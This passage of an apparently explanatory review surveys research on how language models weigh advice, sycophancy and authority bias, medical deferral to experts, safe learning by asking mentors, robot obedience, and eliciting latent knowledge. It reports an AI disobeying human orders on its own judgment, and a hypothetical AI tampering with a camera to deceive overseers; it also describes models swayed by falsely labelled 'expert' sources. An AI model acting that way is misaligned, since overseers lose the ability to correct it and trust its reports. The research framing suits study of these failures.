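Friends had about as much influence as other models in the first experiment and less in the second. Switching was uncommon when the advisers disagreed, happening in 7% to 13% of cases with an expert and 4% to 10% with a friend, depending on the task. The first two columns also include mistakes the models would have made anyway. Without advice, they got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong, only slightly less than when nine other models gave them wrong answers.

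Llama's output probabilities show that it treated an adviser's label as an estimate of reliability. When nine advisers gave the same wrong answer to a reading question, the log-odds of that answer rose by 7.97 if they were labelled experts, 3.70 if labelled models and 2.31 if labelled friends. By Bayes' rule, nine independent advisers would justify these shifts if each expert were right 71% of the time, each model 60% and each friend 56%.

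Trusting the experts more than the friends is not obviously a mistake on a single question, because nothing in the prompt indicated that the experts were guessing, and real experts usually know more than friends do. But anyone can type the word "expert". In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) found that seven of eight models abandoned 45% to 88% of their correct answers after one note from a "verified source" backed a wrong answer. Search results and the output of software tools often reach a model with that kind of label.

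### When the prompt states the accuracy

A model that is told how accurate an adviser is should not also need to know who the adviser is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested this on four-option questions with hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". They sampled up to 500 answers to each question to measure how the hints changed the probability of each answer. In two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, the dog's hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by at least 2 on average, enough to raise a probability from 25% to 71%. A friend's hint had almost the same effect as the dog's, and a professor's had a larger one.

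The researchers then described the source as a predictor with a given accuracy, r. If its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, Bayes' rule says the log-odds of the suggested answer should change by

ln(3r / (1 − r))

A hint should leave the log-odds of the suggested answer unchanged when its stated accuracy is 25%, which is chance, and reduce them when its accuracy is lower. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the log-odds, but it added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 0%, and also when the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you".

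Both models responded to negative information in another form, moving away from X when a professor said that the answer was *not* X. They seem to have reacted mainly to the suggested answer and much less to the description of its source.

Guo and colleagues propose that training could cause this by rewarding models for following hints. They rewarded a small artificial network for choosing the hinted answer, whether or not the source was informative, and it learned to follow both informative and uninformative sources. This shows the mechanism can work, but not that it operated in Qwen or Gemma, whose training records the researchers did not have.

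Larger models at least give more weight to advice from sources described as more accurate. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna, along with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions the models had answered correctly without a hint. The models adopted a suggested wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy increased.

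### Sycophancy and the pull of the prompt

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user more than the evidence supports. A common explanation is that people rate agreeable answers highly, so training for human approval rewards agreement. Shapira and colleagues argue that much of the sycophancy on factual questions comes from a more general tendency to give too much weight to claims in the prompt.

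In experiments, wrong answers from apparently credible sources changed the models' answers more often than the user's own belief did. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. Telling the models that only an independent grader would read the answer, so that agreeing could not please the user, barely changed how often they followed the user's false belief. But an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

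A single sycophancy score can hide very different behaviour. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations with and without one scripted line of disagreement, which either gave the opposite opinion or challenged the answer without offering a new one. On moral questions, an opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers by 38 percentage points, but a mild challenge raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, susceptibility to opposing opinions was almost unrelated to susceptibility to challenges.

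Changing an answer can also be the right response, but a count of changed answers treats every change as sycophancy. On arithmetic questions, an opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, because the disagreement often led it to redo the calculation. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work and abandoned right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

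On the moral questions, the effect of disagreement was about 40 points larger when a model's own answers varied between attempts than when they were always the same. Bayes' rule predicts a difference in this direction.

Language models can follow a passage in the prompt even when it contradicts something they are sure of. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examined cases where a passage contradicts what a model learned in training. When the prompt contained one passage and did nothing to draw out the model's own knowledge, four of five models followed the passage 97% to 100% of the time on facts they were unsure of, and 94% to 99% of the time on facts they were sure of. Following the passage may be reasonable when someone wants a summary of a document, but it would be dangerous if the document were a mistaken medical note.

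Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found that changing a model's internal activity along a single direction could shift it between the answer in the prompt and the one it remembered. A direction found on simple factual conflicts also made models use retrieved documents and rules more. This control is useful when the prompt is known to be right, but on its own it cannot distinguish a good correction from a bad one, because it changes how much the model relies on the prompt in general.

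### When correct feedback fails

Models can also underuse good advice. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten chances to correct wrong answers. After each failure, GPT-4.1 mini explained what had gone wrong, using the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. The researchers removed the final answer from its comments.

The learners were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and three Llama models. They improved quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. On the AIME 2024 maths competition, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the level they could have reached by using all the correct feedback. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the shortfall was 3% to 8%. Another model, o4-mini, classified the two Claude versions' remaining errors. Depending on the task, 62.8% to 100% were failures to use clear and accurate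 feedback, and most of the rest came from faulty feedback.

Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause and ruled out several candidates:

- The model's confidence in its first answer did not predict how much it would improve.
- Models were not consistently worse at accepting corrections about familiar subjects, judged by how often people visit the relevant Wikipedia pages.
- Problems that needed more reasoning steps were not noticeably more resistant to feedback.
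- Different models got stuck on different questions, so a shared set of especially hard questions was not responsible.

Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed helped, but it did not close the gap.

The result on confidence seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that confident models rarely switch, but the tasks differed. Kumaran and colleagues gave models two options, so giving up a wrong answer automatically produced the right one. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the model also had to find a new answer, often by working through a long problem. Their category of "feedback resistance" includes models that accept a correction but cannot carry it out. This inability probably explains some of the failures on multiplication with unfamiliar rules, where no model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten rounds. The figures therefore do not show how often a model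 gave the feedback too little weight.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured what feedback adds in a single revision. They planted errors in good answers to hard questions, mostly about programming and maths. A model wrote feedback in the style of a user, at three levels of detail. The table shows how often two other models fixed the planted error.

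| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, just a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| States that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Points out the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Elsewhere, the paper reports 42.7% for Qwen3-8B without feedback and 77.9% with the full explanation, a slightly larger gain. Feedback helped the weaker model most, presumably because it found fewer errors by itself. Even when told how to fix the errors, Gemini left about one in 23 planted errors unfixed.

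With feedback that real people had written in ordinary conversations, Gemini resolved 89% of the issues they raised, compared with 70% without it. Qwen3-8B resolved 53% with the feedback and 26% without it. These numbers are less certain because a judge model decided whether each issue was resolved, and its decisions on real conversations agreed only weakly with a person's. Still, the results support training on users' follow-up messages, since those messages helped models make repairs they often missed alone.

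Judge models often failed to recognise such repairs. In the real conversations where only Gemini's revision with feedback had fixed the problem, a stronger Gemini model preferred that revision 34% of the time. Judges tended to favour changes in style over corrections of content. Relying on such a judge in an experiment could therefore make human feedback seem useless even when it fixed the answer.

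### Can training improve the weighing?

Training a model to stick to its answers may reduce sycophancy, but it can also make the model reject good corrections. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestions 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same suggestions came from a credible source, Sonnet adopted 98% of them but Opus adopted only 27%, although half were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Instructing models to avoid sycophancy also made them rely less on credible sources.

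In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how four small open-weight models respond to disagreement and to evidence. Bare disagreement from a simulated user led the models to abandon between 17% and 74% of their correct answers, while a note containing real evidence led them to correct between 54% and 64% of their wrong ones. The notes came mostly from human-written sources such as Wikipedia. Every model corrected fewer mistakes when the researchers presented the same notes as the user's own opinion.

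Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task reduced unjustified changes to its answers by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced justified corrections by about 50 points. Ma and colleagues then trained models on examples of resisting bare disagreement together with examples of accepting evidence. Both behaviours improved in 9 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, so joint training can improve how models weigh advice, but not reliably. On questions about obscure subjects, Llama gave in to pressure 47 points less often and accepted evidence at least 13 points more often.

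Sycophancy and the use of reliable sources may be hard to separate because they share parts of the network. Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in each of two older open-weight models and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, but also less responsive to correct information from reliable sources. A separate search for weights that supported the use of reliable sources found about a third of the same weights. Kumar's results suggest that the overlap is only partial. In three families of open-weight models, removing an internal direction linked to sources lowered compliance with sources by 65 to 80 points, while removing the direction linked to users had a much smaller effect on compliance with sources.

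*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models with scripted answers from other models. Four advisers who agreed on a wrong answer overturned 22.8% of correct answers on general multiple-choice questions and 71.0% on short factual questions. Advisers were slightly more persuasive when they gave a one-line reason and less persuasive when they expressed great certainty.

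Five prompting methods that required an immediate answer all reduced one kind of error, either abandoning a correct answer or rejecting correct advice, but increased the other. The strongest method from earlier research, which asked for reflection, helped models keep correct answers 7.9 points more often, but they accepted correct advice 15.3 points less often. On subjects where models could usually derive the answer, asking them to work through the question first helped them keep correct answers 7.2 points more often and accept correct advice 9.6 points more often. Reasoning first brought the same trade-off as the other methods on hard science and on factual recall, where a model cannot derive an answer such as somebody's date of birth.

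### Advisers without a track record

Most of these experiments simplify real advice in ways that affect the results. Bajaj and Tiganj let the models answer only "YES" or "NO", so the models could not write out their reasoning, express doubt or ask for the experts' reasons. Huang and Zhang found that the answer format can distort the measurement. Under pressure, models often leaned towards "no", even when the researchers reversed the question so that "no" meant the opposite verdict. The format also changed which models seemed most sensitive to a challenge.

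Invented advisers make it easy to control accuracy, but they leave out how the adviser reached the answer. Kumaran and colleagues told the model that its adviser had trained on exactly the same data. This suggests that the two would share mistakes, yet the study's ideal observer treated them as independent. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time and the adviser 70%. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on is right 87.5% of the time. If they share enough mistakes to be right together on 65% of questions, an answer they agree on is right only 76% of the time. Agreement would then add almost nothing to the model's own accuracy, and the model's apparently sensible response to it would be another overreaction.

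The tests also presented each question separately, so the models could not learn whom to trust, whereas a person who hears ten wrong answers from an "expert" will stop listening. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) tracks each adviser's reliability. It starts by treating all advisers as equally reliable, then updates its estimates whenever someone verifies an answer. The estimate for a new answer depends on the answer's content and on how the adviser did on similar questions, so an adviser can earn trust in one subject but not another. The system estimates the central model's own reliability in the same way. The method requires verified answers, which are easy to get for arithmetic but not for moral questions or for patients who never return to the hospital.

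## When should a learner ask, defer or overrule?

A triage model in daily use has to decide which patients to show a doctor and what to do when the doctor disagrees with it. Both decisions depend on whose judgement is better, a question psychologists were studying long before machine learning became common.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted the same outcomes. The formula did about as well as the clinicians, or better, in all but one. Grove and colleagues analysed 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%.

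Meehl allowed for an exception. If a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula, because it has no input for broken legs. However, people may think they have found such an exception when they haven't. In Grove and colleagues' analysis, clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included patient interviews, where one might expect them to learn facts that a formula lacks.

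*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to outperform the stronger partner when that was the person, and to underperform it when that was the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence about people working with current systems.

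### Does the expert know something extra?

An expert can be less accurate than a formula and still have useful information that the formula doesn't use. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this. Suppose two patients with internal bleeding have identical records. The doctor admits one, who turns out to need urgent treatment, and sends home the other, who doesn't. Swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. A doctor relying only on the records and guesswork would be as likely to get such a pair wrong as right. If the doctor gets nine out of ten pairs right, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is 11/1,024, or about 1%.

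They applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding at three American hospitals. The formula was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and liver disease. A patient counted as needing admission if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, or if they died or returned to hospital within 30 days.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not |
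|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor decides | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score was at least competitive with the doctors, but the doctors used information that it left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. If the doctors had been guessing, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in ten billion tries. They may, for example, have asked about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not among the score's nine inputs.

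In the other 956 pairs, swapping made no difference, usually because the doctor had admitted both patients. The test therefore shows that the doctors had extra information, but not that they had much. The test can also miss real knowledge when treatment changes the outcome. If the pneumonia records had left out asthma, a doctor who correctly rated asthmatics as high-risk would have looked worse than someone guessing, because intensive care saved those patients. This problem was smaller in the bleeding study because a separate specialist usually decided on urgent treatment after admission.

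### Cases an algorithm cannot tell apart

Few patients match on every measurement, and no two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group together patients whom a chosen family of algorithms cannot tell apart. Within each group, no algorithm in the family makes predictions that track the outcome. If a doctor's opinion still does, it adds information that the algorithms' predictions don't capture.

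Suppose half the patients in a group are ill and no algorithm can tell which ones. The best an algorithm can do is give each patient a 50% chance of being ill, for an average squared error of 0.5² = 0.25. If a doctor is right about 70% of them, the system can predict 70% when the doctor thinks a patient is ill and 30% otherwise, which lowers the error to 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Alur and colleagues prove that using the doctor's opinion lowers the error in a group by at least four times the squared covariance between that opinion and the outcome, less a small allowance for imperfect grouping. The covariance here is 0.1, so the guaranteed reduction is 0.04, which equals the drop from 0.25 to 0.21.

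They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with eight algorithms and three radiologists looking for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But in a group of 148 X-rays, all eight algorithms reported a collapse every time, while the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the healthy patients. Every radiologist also scored higher than every algorithm in that group on a measure of correlation with the truth.

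This advantage is less useful than it sounds, because the radiologists also missed between 7% and 27% of the real cases. Two of them were right 72.3% of the time and the third 65.5%. By comparison, calling every patient ill would have been right 71.6% of the time, since the published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients were ill. The diagnoses treated as correct came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so habits that radiologists share could be mistaken for knowledge.

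*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to the bleeding patients, sorting them into seven groups that small decision trees could not divide further. Doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within groups, but adding them to the predictions lowered the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a reduction that was not statistically significant.

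### Knowledge that would not change the decision

A person's advice can improve a model's prediction without improving the decision based on it. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) define the value of consulting someone as the average loss from keeping the model's choice after hearing the person's opinion. That value is zero if no opinion the person might give would change the best choice.

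If a model considers a patient 50% likely to need admission, and a doctor is right 70% of the time, the doctor's opinion will move the probability to 70% or 30%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the hospital should follow the doctor's recommendation, and consulting raises the chance of a correct decision from 50% to 70%. But if correctly admitting a sick patient is worth five times as much as correctly sending a healthy one home, the hospital should admit anyone whose probability is above 1/6. Both 70% and 30% are above that, so it should admit the patient whatever the doctor says. Only a doctor who was right more than 83% of the time could change the decision.

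Shah and colleagues found this pattern with five radiologists, five conditions and an older X-ray classifier. When correctly clearing a healthy patient and detecting a sick one were worth the same, the cases where a radiologist's opinion most improved the prediction also tended to be the ones where it most improved the decision. The same opinions from the same radiologists had no value for the decision in 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition when correctly clearing a healthy patient was worth five times as much as detecting a sick one.

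Disagreement between doctor and model is therefore a poor way for a hospital to choose which cases need a second look. In the setting with the more unequal stakes, 97.4% of the cases where the two disagreed most would have ended in the same decision anyway.

### Learning to hand cases over

A hospital could use the seven groups of bleeding patients to divide the work. For each group it can admit everyone, send everyone home or let the doctor decide, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. Under one of these policies, doctors decided for only 14% of patients. Among patients who didn't need a bed, it cut the admission rate from 77.0% to 53.6%. But it also admitted only 97.4% of those who did need one, compared with the doctors' 99.7%. Alur and colleagues caution against using it because it falls short of the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines.

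*Learning to defer* trains the prediction and the hand-over together, which helps because a model that will hand some cases to a person doesn't need to be good at them. Suppose half the patients are young and half are old, and the model can learn one of two rules. Rule A is right for 80% of both groups, while rule B is right for 95% of the young and 55% of the old. Rule A is better alone, at 80% against 75%. But if a doctor who is right for 90% of old patients takes all of them, rule A gives 85% overall and rule B gives 92.5%. A designer who trained the model first and added the hand-over later would have chosen rule A.

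Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train both parts with one loss function. The system treats "hand over" as an extra answer alongside the ordinary ones. For each past case, training raises the probability of the correct answer, and also that of handing over if the expert got the case right. Suppose admission is right for 80% of a certain type of patient, and the doctor is right about 90% of them. The average loss is

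−0.8 ln p(admit) − 0.2 ln p(send home) − 0.9 ln p(hand over)

The three probabilities must add up to 1, and the loss is smallest when they are in the proportions 0.8 to 0.2 to 0.9, or about 42%, 11% and 47%. Handing over has the highest probability, so the doctor gets the case. If the doctor were right only 70% of the time, admission would have the highest probability instead. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is *consistent*, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it gives the best possible division of cases.

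Designers can also penalize the system for using the doctor's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a version in which handing over a case incurs a fixed penalty, plus an error penalty if the expert is wrong. With an error penalty of 1, a model that is wrong on 20% of cases should pass them to a doctor who is wrong on 10% if the fixed penalty is 0.05, but keep them if it is 0.15.

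Shah and colleagues compared a deferral classifier with other ways of choosing which X-rays a radiologist should review. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to accuracy when the stakes were equal. "Expected effect" ranks cases by how much the radiologist's likely opinion would improve the decision, and "closest call" ranks them by how close the model is to switching its decision.

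| Share reviewed | Expected effect | Closest call | Learned deferral | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 7.4 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 16.4 | 14.4 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 28.0 | 24.9 | 20.2 |

Learned deferral did worse than random choice when reviews were scarce, but this result does not rule out the whole approach. The classifier was simple, and a version built on a small decision tree came much closer to the best method. Even the simple classifier nearly matched the best method when detecting disease was worth five times as much as clearing a healthy patient. The X-ray model was also weak. Reviewing a random tenth of the images added 3.9 points, which means that about four in ten reviews corrected a wrong decision, net of any that introduced an error.

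In many hospitals, doctors decide when to follow a model's risk score. One doctor may ignore the score for patients with high blood pressure, and another for patients over 65. The best score for the first doctor is the most accurate one for patients without high blood pressure, which may not be the best score for the second. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that a single model can be nearly the best for all such doctors, as long as each overrides it by a fairly simple rule based on recorded facts.

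### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Learning to defer requires records of past cases, including the expert's decisions. A learner that starts without records has to learn by acting, and some of its mistakes may be permanent. Suppose it must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. It can only find out which is which by trying one, so no method of trial and error can guarantee a good result, but a mentor who already knows the better action can show it to the learner.

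In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy studied a learner that can let a mentor act in its place. The mentor may be mediocre, but must never take an unsafe action and must sometimes take the best one. If the mentor takes the best action one time in ten, a learner that watches for long enough will see it, conclude that it is safe, and then take it every time. The learner can therefore outperform its mentor. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out that Kosoy's proof requires the number of situations and the number of hypotheses about the world to be finite.

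Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proposed a learner that keeps a set of plausible models of the world, plans for the worst of them, and defers to a mentor when its worst-case prospects look poor. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will, with high probability, avoid causing unprecedented events, and that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor while deferring less and less. But they compare only the rewards available from the learner's current situation onward. By that comparison alone, a learner already caught in a trap does as well as its mentor, because the mentor could do no better from there.

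Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead judge a learner by its chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe. This standard is demanding because small risks accumulate. A learner that is 99.9% safe each day has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 days. The learner's *regret* is the mentor's chance of surviving the whole period minus the learner's own chance.

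They first proved that asking for help is not always enough to avoid catastrophe. If situations lie along a line and the safe action switches unpredictably from one narrow band to the next, the learner cannot use an answer about one band to work out what is safe in its neighbours. When there are many more bands than questions, the learner must guess in most of them, and over a long enough period it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

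The guarantee therefore needs two assumptions. The first, *local generalisation*, is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Using the mentor's action from a situation at distance d changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, for some constant L. If L is 0.5 and two patients differ by 0.02 on some scale, treating one like the other adds at most one percentage point of risk. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family simple enough that it could be learned if mistakes were harmless. The family must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if situations arrive with enough randomness. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers the family could fit.

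The learner gives every policy in the family a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It occasionally asks the mentor at random, which keeps the weights accurate and limits how often it makes mistakes. It also asks when it is about to take an action that it hasn't seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

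The rate of asking can fall to zero because each answer also covers the situations around it, so the learner gradually runs out of unfamiliar ones. For longer periods the distance rule must be stricter, which means more questions in total, but their number grows more slowly than the number of steps. If a situation has n dimensions and the period has T steps, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

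regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1)) and questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

With one dimension, the learner asks for help on about 10% of steps in a run of a million and 1% in a run of a trillion. With ten dimensions, it asks on about 72% of steps in a run of a million. A patient's record has far more than ten dimensions, so although the result proves that a learner can become self-sufficient, doing so with patient records would take too many steps to be practical.

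The 2025 paper extends the guarantee from survival to rewards. The learner gets a single run with no resets and may never see the same situation twice. Its rewards are compared with those the mentor earns in a separate run from the same starting point, so a learner that falls into a trap on the first step loses reward on every later step. Plaut and colleagues prove that the learner's total shortfall and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

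A learner of this kind would have treated the asthmatics correctly, because it observes only what its mentor does, and doctors sent those patients to intensive care. It never observes the outcomes that misled the pneumonia model. But it would fail if nobody recorded asthma, because two patients with identical records would then need different treatment, which violates local generalisation. It also isn't guaranteed to do better than its mentor. *Learning Theory*, from the UK's AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists a related open problem: whether a learner can keep its regret low in a world with traps when none of its hypotheses about that world is exactly right.

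### When disobedience serves the person

All these learners accept the mentor's answer once they ask for it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that a machine should sometimes disobey. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if the car is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

In their model, a person gives a robot an order in each round, and the robot chooses whether to follow it. The person knows what they want but makes random mistakes, ordering better actions more often than worse ones. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then does whatever is best by that estimate. Suppose someone always prefers tea but asks for coffee by mistake on 20% of days. An obedient robot serves the right drink on 80% of days. A robot that has worked out the preference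 serves tea every day, disobeying the 20% of orders that are for coffee.

Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model of the person, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better if the person ever makes mistakes. It eventually follows only the orders that are right. People who make more mistakes have more to gain from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

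The proof depends on the robot's model being right. Suppose the person really does want coffee on one day in five, after a night shift, and the robot has no information about shifts. The orders look the same as before, so the robot again treats coffee as a mistake and serves tea. It is now wrong on 20% of days, while the obedient robot is never wrong. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots missing some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than fully obedient ones, so a designer who is unsure what matters to people should include too many features rather than too few.

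How a robot estimates a person's preferences also affects when it obeys. A robot that picks the preferences under which the person's orders are most probable will follow the first order it receives whenever some set of preferences could justify it. Its actions also don't change if it misjudges how error-prone the person is. Neither is true of the theoretically best robot, which averages over all possible preferences.

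Milli and colleagues used the first property as a safeguard. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks separately whether any preferences it can represent would explain each one. If it can't explain several of them, it concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this reduced the harm from missing features and caused no loss when the model was complete. The check would miss the night shifts, though, because a preference for coffee explains an order for coffee.

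These experiments simulated people with formulas that made random mistakes. Someone who makes the same mistake every time would teach the robot that the mistake is what they want. Each round was also independent of the next, so wrongly overruling the person could do no harm beyond that round. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now designers should make them err towards obedience. Their robot also had no way to ask whether the person really meant coffee, which would have settled the matter with only a short interruption.

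## Can people teach a model that has learned more than they can check?

The mentors and doctors in these studies could usually judge individual cases. Judging them gets harder when a model has learned from more data than anyone can read. At one minute per record, a person would need about 1,900 years without a break to read a billion patient records. If such a model recommends sending a patient home because of a pattern across millions of records, a doctor who disagrees cannot easily tell whether the pattern is real or misleading, like the asthma rule.

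People can still label the easy cases, but good answers on those cases do not determine how the model will answer hard ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and picks a plan whose predicted video looks good. Some plans make the video look good by leaving a fake diamond on the pedestal or tampering with the camera. The system must have represented the tampering somehow, because it predicted the video correctly, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

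Suppose they train it to answer such questions, using scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the truth. Two different models would answer correctly throughout this training. A *direct translator* answers from the system's own information about the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers match on every simple scene but differ when a plan is complicated enough to fool the person.

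Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people get 20 of 1,000 labels wrong, an accurate direct translator matches 980 of them and an accurate simulator matches all 1,000. Even if every label were correct, both would match all 1,000, and training might produce either.

### A text that people can judge

In 2020 Paul Christiano proposed letting people's judgement decide how a model generalises, which he called learning the prior. A *prior* is the set of probabilities someone gives to different hypotheses before seeing the data. A neural network has an implicit prior that nobody chose for being sensible. Its design and training make some of the functions that fit the data easier to find than others.

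Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021) under the name *imitative generalisation*. In her example, people want to label dog breeds, and every husky in the labelled photos stands on snow. A network trained on them may learn to recognise snow and then miss huskies on grass. The labellers know what dogs are but not what the breeds look like.

The method searches for a text, z, that would help these people label the photos. It looks for the text with the highest score:

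score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible people find the text before they see the labelled photos. P(y | x, z) is the probability people give to the correct label y of photo x if they take the text as true, and the sum covers all the labelled photos.

The table uses invented numbers to compare two texts. The snow text defines a husky as any dog in a snowy picture, while the wolf text describes it as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog with pointed ears. Readers of the wolf text do slightly worse on the labelled photos than readers of the snow text because they confuse huskies with similar breeds.

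| | Snow text | Wolf text |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 0.001 (log −6.9) | 0.2 (log −1.6) |
| Probability given to the correct label of each photo | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Score with 100 photos | −6.9 − 5.1 = −12.0 | −1.6 − 7.3 = −8.9 |
| Score with 1,000 photos | −6.9 − 51.3 = −58.2 | −1.6 − 72.6 = −74.2 |

Under Bayes' rule, plausibility counts once, while every photo adds to the measure of fit, so the snow text ranks first from about 250 photos onward. Human judgement therefore decides only between texts that fit about equally well.

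A better search would find a third text, which describes the wolf-like dog and adds that the photographers in this collection always found their huskies on snow. Its readers could match the snow text's 0.95, and they would know not to expect snow outside this collection. If people gave it a plausibility of 0.02, it would score −55.2 on 1,000 photos, higher than either of the other two texts. For the pneumonia records, the equivalent text would say that asthmatics survived because of intensive care.

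People then use the winning text to label a random sample of the new photos, and a network learns to imitate those labels and labels the rest. This network still has its own implicit prior, but its training sample comes from the same photos it will label, and people can use the text to check any of its answers. During the search, other networks learn to predict people's plausibility ratings and labels, since nobody could rate every candidate text.

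Testing can still miss rare failures. A final network that gives a disastrous answer once in 100,000 cases has a 90% chance of giving none in 10,000 test cases.

### Texts that are too long, too persuasive or empty

A guide to dog breeds fits in a book, but Barnes doubted that people could make any sense of a written account of everything learned by AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

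One response is to have two models debate what the text implies for a given case, quoting only the relevant passages. This helps with labelling, because labelling a photo of a husky requires only the page on wolf-like dogs. It helps less with judging whether the text is plausible, because that depends on the whole text. A thousand independent claims that are each 99% plausible have only a 0.004% chance of all being true, and real claims also support or contradict one another in ways that no single passage shows.

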